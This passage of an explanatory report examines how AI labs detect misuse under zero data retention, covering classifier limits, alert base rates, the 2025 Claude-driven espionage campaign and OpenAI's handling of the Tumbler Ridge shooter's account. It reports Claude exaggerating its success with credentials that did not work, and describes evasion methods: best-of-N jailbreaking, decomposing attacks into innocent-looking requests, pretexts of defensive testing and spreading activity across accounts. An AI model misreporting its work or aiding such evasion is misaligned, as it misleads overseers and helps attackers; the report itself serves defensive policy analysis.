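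The revised system card of 11 June says that these requests now fall back to an Opus model, as in the other three areas. API users get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives. In a note added the same day, Interconnects credited Anthropic with quickly addressing a key concern but said the change had not fully restored trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting AI research requests altogether.

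The hidden safeguard did not break Anthropic's launch promise, which was to give notice of fallbacks in three areas. The safeguard was not a fallback, and it covered a fourth area. But the critics were also right, because anyone who read only the announcement would reasonably have concluded that Fable would always notify them when a safeguard had changed their answer, and at launch that was false.

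When a company builds a product on Fable, Anthropic reports a refusal or fallback to that company's software, so whether the user learns of it depends on the company.

### What the check cannot see

Fable's second classifier assesses a conversation, so it can take earlier turns into account. 10a Labs, an outside testing firm, found that the classifiers reacted to risky words and also to the overall pattern of an attack once enough of its pieces appeared together. But the classifiers can detect that pattern only if the pieces are in the same conversation.

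In tests of Fable 5.1, the firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was work its policy permits. The other 10 consisted of requests that the policy allows individually, but the safeguards blocked requests that stated the overall aim. None of the 11 produced a complete working exploit from Fable alone. A classifier strict enough to stop these requests one at a time would also block a good deal of ordinary programming and teaching.

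Some of the evidence, such as who owns the login program, is not in the conversation. A classifier also cannot track an answer after the user copies it to another machine or pastes it into a different model.

Distillation is even harder to recognise from a single conversation, because a rival can collect answers to ordinary questions through thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped offering new accounts an API editing option that distillers had used to extract the model's reasoning, so blocking this method on those accounts no longer depends on a classifier detecting it. The remaining methods are easiest to detect from the combined activity of many accounts.

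## Detecting misuse spread over many sessions

Real-time classifiers can miss a campaign spread over several sessions or accounts, such as an intruder's questions about the login software of many firms. To detect one, the lab has to compare past requests, which it doesn't keep under zero data retention. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each looked for a way to monitor customers who want zero data retention without storing those customers' data.

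### Evidence that builds up across requests

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one will work. If each variation has probability *q* of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* gets through is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

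If a safeguard stops 99.5% of attempts, an attacker who tries 500 times has about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. The hundreds of failed attempts reveal the attacker, but only if someone counts them across sessions.

A provider can count failures without keeping the prompts. Even under its older zero-data-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often an account triggers them. An attacker whose requests never trigger a classifier is harder to catch.

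Bayes' rule, applied earlier to a single request, also shows how weak evidence from several requests can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious user is twice as likely as an honest one to send a certain request. If the odds that the account is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, one such request raises them only to 1 to 500, which may be too low to justify a block. Ten such requests raise them to about even if the evidence from each is independent, but it often isn't. For example, a professional software tester with ten clients might send the same ten requests, and after the first few, the rest would mostly indicate that this person tests software for a living.

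Some real attacks run across sessions. In September, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*).

Account theft also shows up mainly over time. Help Net Security points out that each request a thief sends with a stolen key can look ordinary. A record of the past month might show that the key's owner wrote invoicing software every weekday and that someone is now using the key at night to search for flaws in hospital systems. An agent that exceeds its instructions can be just as hard to spot from a single request. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A reviewer can recognise this only by comparing the instruction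 with the agent's later actions.

If a laboratory keeps a record of prompts, it can also search the past month's traffic for earlier uses of an attack technique it has just learned about.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its Covered Models for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Covered Models are Claude models that are a substantial step up in ability and more dangerous if misused. The rule took effect in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and now applies to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both.

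OpenAI also keeps API abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved customers can have their prompts and answers excluded. Anthropic removed that option for its strongest models. Most of its customers, including everyone on a consumer plan, were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. A company with zero data retention could turn on the 30-day period for a single workspace and leave its others as they were, though only with older models.

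This was not enough for many regulated businesses. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they generally understood the reasons for retention but found it difficult to use a model that required it. A company that lets another firm store its data may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. An Anthropic reviewer lacks the clearance that a law firm's staff have to read a client's file, however carefully Anthropic logs the access.

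Help Net Security also noted that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that it had to be 30 days. Any fixed window favours patient attackers. With a 30-day window, someone who sends one suspicious request every five weeks never has two on record at once, though 20 requests would take nearly two years. A longer window would catch slower attackers but expose more customer secrets in a breach.

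OpenAI made use of the discontent by previewing Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers, including members of a security group that the largest US banks belong to.

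### How the two designs work

Both designs store the conversations with the customer and use software to look for patterns in them. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by Convective, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, describes OpenAI's version. When a safety classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's cloud storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not set the storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to each record but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption key, OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record.

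OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only a "safety signal" giving its category and severity. OpenAI can use this signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can choose to share some of them with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

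The sampling rule affects how well this system can catch the attacks it was built for. Suppose the rule picked one exchange in 20 at random, and an attacker sent 40 requests without triggering a classifier. The customer's storage would hold about two of the 40, which might not be enough to reveal a pattern. A higher sampling rate would help, but the customer would have to store and protect more data.

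In Anthropic's version, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they open what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect the case from its cloud storage or feed it into the software it uses to track security alerts. The case doesn't include prompts or answers, so an analyst who wants to read the conversation has to find it in the customer's own records.

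| | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft cloud storage | The customer's Amazon or Google cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer and OpenAI, if the customer turns on its own key | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| What software reads it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on some platforms |
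| Who receives the alert | The customer | The customer |
| What the laboratory's staff learn | Category and severity | Not specified in the September announcement |
| Who reviews the content | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |

In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to receive the alert. Eight days later, Anthropic announced an option for business customers that was close to OpenAI's position. Anthropic may receive less information than OpenAI does under this option, since OpenAI has confirmed that it receives a signal and Anthropic has described only the one that goes to the customer.

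"Zero data retention" now means only that the laboratory keeps no content. The Stack points out that Anthropic's system still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's software can monitor. A customer that chose zero retention so that no record would exist for a thief to steal or a court to demand has lost that benefit, and now has to guard a store of its own most sensitive prompts.

Child sexual abuse material is an exception. US law requires providers to report it, so OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible abuse material and has staff review them, regardless of the customer's arrangement.

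### What the companies have delivered

OpenAI promised to start rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. According to Convective, a phased rollout to API customers began on 22 September. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists the system among its data controls and refers readers to an appendix of the white paper. Any project that combines GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most dangerous security model, with zero data retention must use Private Safety Processing.

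The documentation describes two further arrangements, which OpenAI can impose on particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted content on its own systems, but its staff cannot review it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, but only when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

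Anthropic took longer. Its system reached the first customers in late November, as Europa Press reported in *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). The system is now in public beta. In its September announcement, Anthropic also promised support for Microsoft's cloud, but has not yet added it.

Customers give up some features in exchange. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that customers on the new system cannot submit new batch jobs, in which the API processes a large set of requests in the background, because Anthropic would have to store the jobs. Customers that use their own encryption key also lose structured outputs, which force a Covered Model's answers into a fixed format. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

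Until the system reaches them, eligible customers can use Fable with ordinary zero data retention for internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check this traffic, but nobody keeps the content that would reveal a slow campaign. Anthropic has therefore accepted, temporarily and for selected customers, the risk it cited in June as its reason for ending zero data retention. That is defensible if the customers are mostly large banks with good security. But thieves steal credentials from banks too, and Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

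Neither company gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its system. Customers will need both to know how many people to assign to the alerts.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if nearly everyone it monitors is honest. Let *b* be the share of sessions that are malicious (the base rate), *d* the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags, and *f* the share of honest sessions that it flags by mistake. Then

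share of alerts that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory's business customers have 500,000 user accounts, each with 20 sessions a month, or 10 million sessions in total. Ten of the accounts belong to attackers, so 200 sessions are malicious. A detector flags 95% of malicious sessions and 0.1% of legitimate ones.

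It therefore flags 190 malicious sessions and about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the alerts are correct. At 20 minutes per alert, the laboratory needs about 23 full-time reviewers. For half the alerts to be correct, the laboratory would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 53,000.

Examining an account's sessions together can help far more than modestly improving the detector. Suppose the laboratory opens a case only when the detector flags three or more of an account's sessions in a month. All ten attackers will almost certainly reach three. If false alarms occur at random, an honest account has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of reaching three. On average, fewer than one honest account among the 500,000 will do so, and nearly every case will involve a real attacker.

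But false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. Suppose 500 of the accounts belong to professional security testers, whose authorised work sets off the detector in one session out of five. These accounts produce 2,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, and about 400 of the 500 reach three flags in a month.

| When a reviewer gets a case (invented figures) | Cases a month | Real cases | Share that are real |
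|---|---|---|---|
| Any flagged session | 10,190 sessions | 190 | 1.9% |
| Three flags on one account, with random false alarms | 10 or 11 accounts | 10 | about 95% |
| Three flags on one account, with 500 professional testers | about 407 accounts | 10 | 2.5% |

The share of real cases falls back to almost where it started. The workload is still much smaller, and three reviewers could handle 407 cases even at an hour each. They could do better if they knew which accounts belonged to approved testers and what each tester had permission to attack. Without this, a reviewer has to work out from the conversations alone whether the owner of a hospital's network agreed to the test.

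An attacker can also defeat the three-flag rule by using 20 stolen accounts for one session each. To catch this, the laboratory has to link the accounts by other means, such as shared payment details, network addresses or unusual wording. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to detect misuse coordinated across accounts. That is easiest when the accounts belong to one customer. If they belong to 20 customers, the evidence is in 20 separate stores, possibly under 20 different keys. Neither company explained in its announcement how its software would compare them.

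Sending alerts to customers divides the review work, but each customer's team rarely sees a real attacker. A bank with 5,000 of the 500,000 accounts would receive about 100 false alarms a month if it reviewed every flagged session, and would face a real attacker about once every ten months. By then, its analysts may have learned to close these alerts without reading them. But the bank's analysts have an advantage over the laboratory because they can phone the employee who sent a strange request. A two-minute call might settle a question that an outside reviewer could not answer from the transcript.

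### When the customer reviews itself

The main weakness of both designs is that only the customer reads the evidence, and the customer may be the one misusing the model. How much this matters depends on the kind of customer.

If a thief is using the customer's key, the customer has a strong reason to act on an alert, because it is paying for the stolen usage and may be liable for the damage. Customer review works well here, and probably better than review by the laboratory, since the customer can recognise which sessions are not its own. Customer review has a similar advantage when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer knows what they were.

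A careless customer may have nobody reading the alerts. Large banks already monitor their staff for misconduct and can add the alerts to that work. A software company with 12 employees may send them to an address that nobody checks, or to the engineer whose agent is causing them.

A malicious customer can learn from the alert that the laboratory's software has detected the attack, then change its methods or move to another account. A company set up to resell access could read each case, learn which patterns trigger the detector, and pass this on to its buyers.

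OpenAI replies that it does not depend on the customer's verdict. It receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them, and it can place a customer under Safety Retention if it suspects something severe. In the invented example, though, category and severity would not let OpenAI tell the ten attackers from the 397 testers among the 407 accounts that produced alerts about hacking. If it suspended all 407, it would punish about 40 honest customers for every attacker. The honest customers could appeal, but they might have to reveal the material they had used zero data retention to protect.

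The problem is worst for GPT-6 Cyber. Its users have permission to write exploits, so an alert for exploit writing would be almost no evidence of misuse. A useful signal would have to include something more specific, such as that the agent had attacked an address outside the list of permitted systems. OpenAI would still not need to see the prompts.

Safety Retention is the best defense against a malicious customer because it lets OpenAI see the content. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in advance, which gives an attacker time to stop. The misuse may then end without OpenAI learning who was behind it or what they had already done.

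Anthropic agrees that human review has value, because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. It argues that regulated companies should use their own staff for this, since they already have the training and clearance. That argument is persuasive in the case of the banks that helped design the system. For customers in general, Anthropic relies more on limiting the system to eligible organisations, and its real-time classifiers continue to block requests whatever the customer does with its alerts. Anthropic has also reserved the right to withdraw the temporary zero-retention option in response to misuse, but to use that right well it needs to know about the misuse, and a customer that reviews its own activity is unlikely to report it.

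A laboratory could reduce the problem without reading everyone's prompts. It could require customers to answer severe alerts within a few days, and treat silence as a reason to restrict the account. For disputed cases, the laboratory and the customer could agree in advance on an independent reviewer cleared to see the customer's material. Gogia's observation about OpenAI's system applies to both: zero data retention has moved the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it. A laboratory that relies on customers to investigate should therefore at least check that they do.

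### Cloud platforms and consumer accounts

Many companies reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Google, and the provider's role depends on which version they buy. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the retained data. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud company keeps the data, and the 30-day rule still applies. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring on these two platforms, and all the data stays inside its systems.

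This arrangement suits a bank that already trusts Amazon with its records, but it also helps an attacker who uses Claude through Amazon for one part of a job, through Google for another, and directly from Anthropic for the rest, because each company then holds only part of the evidence. To combine that evidence, the companies would have to exchange at least some signals about suspicious users, and Anthropic's September announcement does not describe any such exchange.

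Some businesses use Claude through a product built by another company. Anthropic lets some of these developers offer temporary zero data retention to their business customers, and is working to support such products under the new system. The developer and its customer will then have to decide which of them receives the alerts. The developer can see patterns across all its customers, but those customers may have forbidden it to look at their content.

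Neither scheme covers consumer accounts. Zero data retention has never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, as Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* also notes. Anthropic keeps conversations from all its consumer plans. An independent researcher doing security work on a personal Pro plan therefore leaves details of clients' unpatched systems with the lab, while a bank doing the same work can keep them in its own storage.

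This difference makes some sense for detection. Anyone with an email address can open a consumer account, so attackers can collect many of them, and the laboratory needs the content to tell which ones are linked. A bank has passed more checks and has more to lose. But a journalist or a doctor in a small practice can have secrets as sensitive as a bank's, and neither company has explained why such people must buy a business product to protect those secrets.

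### Proving that nobody can look

Customers mostly have to trust what the laboratories say about who can read their data. Gogia thought OpenAI's design was entirely feasible and that verifying it would be the hard part. Keeping the data in the customer's storage does not solve this, because the laboratory's software still has to decrypt the records to analyse them, and the model has to read each prompt to answer it. The customer cannot see whether the software also saves a copy.

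OpenAI is testing a technical answer called Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of customers began a pilot in November. Private Inference relies on confidential computing, in which prompts and responses stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so even the company running the computer cannot read them. The hardware can produce a signed statement identifying the software it is running. The customer's system checks this statement before sending any data, and refuses to send it if the software is not the expected version.

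The same method could work for safety monitoring. A detector could run inside the isolated hardware, read the customer's conversations, and send out only a category and a severity. The customer would then have technical evidence, not just a contract, that nothing else had left the hardware.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads this work, lists problems that remain, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the signed statement proves only which program is running, and someone still has to inspect that program to confirm that it leaks nothing. If every customer could inspect the detector, attackers could too, and they would learn how to avoid it. An outside auditor could inspect it on the customers' behalf, but would have to do so again each time the laboratory changed the detector, which the laboratory will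 want to do within hours of a new jailbreak appearing.

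## From an alert to a decision

After software raises an alert, the laboratory has to choose a response, either by applying a rule or by having a person decide. Blocking an honest user by mistake wastes a few minutes of their time, while a mistaken report to the police can bring armed officers to an innocent person's home. The more harm a mistaken response would do, the stronger the evidence for it should be. But the most serious cases are often the most urgent, so a laboratory may have to act before it has all the evidence it wants.

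### The range of responses

A sensible way to organise the responses, from mildest to most severe, would be as follows:

| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides | How fast | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the request | One request or answer that looks forbidden | A classifier | While the user waits | Let the request through |
| Warn the user | Repeated blocks | An automatic rule | In the same session | Delete the warning from the account's record |
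| Limit the account | Several flags that fit together | A rule, with staff checking a sample | Within minutes | Lift the limit after a quiet period or a complaint |
| Suspend the account | Strong evidence of serious or repeated misuse | A trained reviewer, or a rule in an emergency | Within hours | Restore the account, though interrupted work may be lost |
| Open a human investigation | A serious pattern that software cannot explain | An investigations team | Start within hours, finish within days | Close the case and delete any copied material |
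| Warn victims or other companies | An identifiable target and signs of a real attack | A senior investigator, with legal advice | As soon as the target is known | Send a correction |
| Tell the police or a government | A credible risk of serious harm, or a legal duty | Senior staff, with outside experts for hard cases | At once if a life is at risk | Send a correction, which may not undo the effects |

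A laboratory doesn't have to take these steps in order. It may open an investigation before it suspends anyone, and a threat to someone's life can justify calling the police within the hour.

Suppose an alert shows that one account has asked about the login programs of eleven firms. The laboratory could limit the account at once, since that does an honest tester little harm, and have a reviewer ask for proof of permission. If the user has contracts with all eleven firms, the reviewer lifts the limit. If the user has none and the conversations show attempts to break in, the reviewer should suspend the account and try to warn the firms, whose names may appear in the copied code.

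The laboratory should cut off as little of a business customer's access as it can. If a thief is using one of the payments firm's API keys, cancelling that key stops the thief. Suspending the whole firm would also shut down its customer-service chatbot, even though the firm is the victim.

Suspending an account also tips off the attacker, who may move to one that nobody is watching. Waiting gives investigators a chance to find the attacker's other accounts and victims, but it lets the attacker keep using the laboratory's model in the attack.

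### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic faced this choice in mid-September 2025, when it detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

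The attackers split each intrusion into plausible requests and told Claude they were running defensive tests for legitimate security firms. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second, which no human team could match. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It also told industry partners. It published a report in November, about two months after the detection, without naming the victims or the authorities.

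Banning accounts along the way was probably the right choice, given how fast the attackers worked. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw and develop an exploit, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Extracting and sorting a database took another two to six hours. If Anthropic had left every account open for ten days to watch the group, the group could have used them to steal data from several more organisations.

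Claude often exaggerated its success, which made it harder to warn the victims accurately. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who trusted the transcripts without checking them would have told some organisations about break-ins that never happened. A laboratory in this position can warn every target early of the attempted attack, then check the evidence before telling any of them that the attacker got in.

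Anthropic did not publish how long it took to send its first warnings to victims. That time would be a better measure of its response than the length of the investigation, because victims can change their passwords as soon as they hear of the attack.

Afterwards, Anthropic improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began to build prototypes of systems for detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

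In the espionage case, the laboratory could watch the crime as it happened. OpenAI had much less evidence in June 2025, when its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a British Columbia town of about 2,400. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

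O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister how the company handled the case. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it did not find "credible and imminent planning". The user then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

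The messages that triggered the review described scenarios involving gun violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Logic, a Canadian business publication. In a lawsuit, the government of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the allegation.

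The lesson for other laboratories depends on whether that allegation is true. If the reviewers thought the case met the threshold and executives overruled them, OpenAI's main problem was who had the final say. A rule that lets trained reviewers make a referral, and requires any executive who disagrees to record why, would address that. If everyone agreed that the case fell short, the threshold needs examining.

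Either way, the ban did little to make anyone safer. It closed one ChatGPT account, but the danger came from a person with access to guns, who could open another. It also separated that person's later conversations from the history that had worried the reviewers. A ban is appropriate when a user needs the model to do harm, but when a user might commit violence without it, a laboratory should decide separately whether to make a referral and watch for the user's return.

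### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. The new criteria allow for cases where a user may pose an imminent risk without telling ChatGPT the target, means or timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

That last statement is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because anyone can redraw a rule to include a case whose outcome they already know. Judging the new rule requires knowing how many other accounts it sends to the police and how many of their owners were dangerous, and O'Leary gave no figures for either.

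O'Leary said the work with outside experts dated from "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so it probably began before the shooting. If OpenAI had applied the looser criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violent content, it might have referred this account in time. A laboratory that lowers its threshold for referral should review its recent borderline cases again.

OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use. Direct contacts could save hours in an emergency. Without them, an employee in San Francisco may not know whom to call at the police in a small Canadian town, and the officer who answers may not know what to make of the call.

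### Lawsuits and a bill in Canada

Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits in California. Teachers and students from the school filed another 30 in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new cases on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September.

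OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. It says the case concerns the province's own policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that most witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replies that OpenAI was in the United States when it decided not to report the account.

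On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had relied partly on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies' disclosure of users' electronic communications, but the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. Her order does not settle whether OpenAI was negligent, but it suggests that a conversation with a chatbot may not have the same legal protection as an email.

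The logs may also help in judging how well the milder responses, such as blocking requests, worked. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards. If so, OpenAI failed both to block requests and to refer the account.

In June the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a regulator for social media and chatbots. The bill would require the regulator to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025 because it requires neither a plan nor imminent danger.

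The bill does not create a general duty to report. It asks for guidelines about what companies "should" do. However, companies would have to describe any procedures they have for going to the police and disclose how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants the bill passed quickly and has called for "clear, enforceable expectations" on reporting threats. Parliament was still considering the bill in October, when the justice minister tabled the statement on constitutional rights published in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026). The rights at stake include freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches.

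### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

People write about violence for many reasons, such as drafting a crime novel, venting about a former partner, or describing intrusive thoughts that frighten them. Very few go on to hurt anyone, so a provider that sets a low threshold for reporting users will report many harmless people, but with a high threshold it will miss some of the rare attackers.

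To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a company's reviewers examine 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of the account holders will later attack someone.

| Rule for referral (invented figures) | People referred | Future attackers among them | Harmless people referred per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states a target, a means and a time | 50 | 2 | 24 |
| Credible signs of danger, even without those details | 3,000 | 12 | 249 |
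| Any violent content that reaches a reviewer | 20,000 | 20 | 999 |

Loosening the rule adds more harmless people for each additional attacker than the averages in the last column show. Moving from the strict rule to the middle one adds 2,940 harmless people and ten attackers, or 294 harmless people for each additional attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the loosest adds 2,124 harmless people for each additional attacker.

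Whether 294 is too many depends on what happens to them. If an officer checks a name, finds nothing and closes the file, most people would accept that to prevent a murder. If armed police arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis, the visit may get somebody killed. The police can prevent an attack only if they have the time and legal power to act on the referral.

A low threshold can also drive people away. Someone with violent thoughts might tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, and the chatbot could direct them to help. If they expect it to call the police, they may keep quiet or use a model on their own computer. If the middle rule caused a third of the attackers it would have caught to do this, it would catch eight instead of twelve, and the number of harmless people per additional attacker would rise from 294 to 490. The company would also lose its chance to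 calm those who left.

Emily Laidlaw, a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, considers reporting every suspicion "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She supports including AI companies in the legislation, but told The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold very narrowly.

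*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian policy institute CIGI, makes a more specific case against a legal duty to report. Health professionals find it hard to predict violence even when they know a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons. An AI company usually has only fragments of conversation, and a legal duty would encourage it to over-report to protect itself. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had only the shooter's chats, while the police knew about her mental health crises and the guns in her home.

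This last fact can also support reporting. OpenAI could not tell whether the user had a gun, while the police could not see what she was writing. Each piece of evidence was weaker alone, and a referral was the obvious way to combine them. A referral might not have prevented the attack, since the police had not prevented it with what they already knew. But a company shouldn't demand proof that a user has the means to carry out an attack before it contacts the organisation best placed to check.

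The company could make a lower threshold less harmful by disclosing information in stages. It would first send the police a name, a location and a short description of the concern. Officers would check these against their records and use a legal process to request the conversations only if they found something such as a registered weapon or an earlier threat. The police would have to delete the names of people they found no reason to pursue, to avoid creating a permanent register of people with dark thoughts.

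Bill C-34 could either increase or reduce how much companies monitor conversations. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will lead companies to monitor more conversations and send more of them to the police. That seems likely for a company that already scans its traffic. But the bill explicitly does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and a company that scans less would find fewer cases to report and have fewer decisions to defend in court.

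OpenAI's 2025 threshold looks too strict, because a person planning an attack has little reason to tell a chatbot when it will happen. The revised rule is better in principle. To show that it works, OpenAI should publish how many people it refers each year and, where the police will share the information, how many of those referrals led them to a real threat.

### Suspension and appeal

If OpenAI refers someone to the police by mistake, that person may never find out and so cannot appeal. Users do learn about blocks and suspensions, which the lab can reverse. Under a fair procedure, the lab would tell the user what kind of rule they appear to have broken and roughly when, and someone who did not make the first decision would hear the appeal. The lab would also set a deadline for deciding the appeal, because a security firm that goes three weeks without its tools may lose a client.

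The laboratory cannot give the user a complete explanation, because attackers would open accounts just to learn what triggers the classifier. It could name the category, such as writing an exploit for a system outside the permitted list, and ask the user for evidence of permission. An honest tester can provide that evidence without knowing how the classifier works.

Daybreak customers who think OpenAI has blocked a legitimate request can contact support. They provide details such as the request ID, the time, the exact error and a brief description of the task with the sensitive parts removed. They also say whether they own the system or have permission to test it. OpenAI asks them not to send secrets, exploit targets or other companies' confidential data unless it specifically requests them.

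This works when a classifier has plainly misread a defensive task, because OpenAI can look up the block and compare it with the description. It is less useful in a dispute about permission, since an intruder could write the same description as an honest tester. OpenAI's guidance covers blocked requests, not suspended accounts.

While an appeal is pending, a laboratory can often withdraw only the special permission. A Daybreak user, for example, could go back to the standard safeguards. This protects outsiders from most of the additional danger, and an honest user can still use ChatGPT to write emails and fix ordinary bugs.

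### Appeals when the laboratory cannot read the content

Some business customers now keep their flagged conversations in their own storage, and OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity. If OpenAI suspends such a customer, it cannot point to the sentence that raised concern, and to defend itself, the customer may have to reveal the secrets it was protecting.

A laboratory could check the records with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file. The procedure would have four steps:

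1. When the detector flags an exchange, the laboratory's software computes a hash of the prompt and answer together with a random number. The laboratory keeps the hash, and the customer keeps the exchange and the number.
2. If the customer appeals, it hands over the exchange and the random number.
3. The laboratory computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the record is genuine.
4. The laboratory compares the records it has received with its own index of alerts, to see whether the customer left out any inconvenient ones.

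The random number is there because somebody could otherwise guess a short prompt, compute its hash and confirm the guess.

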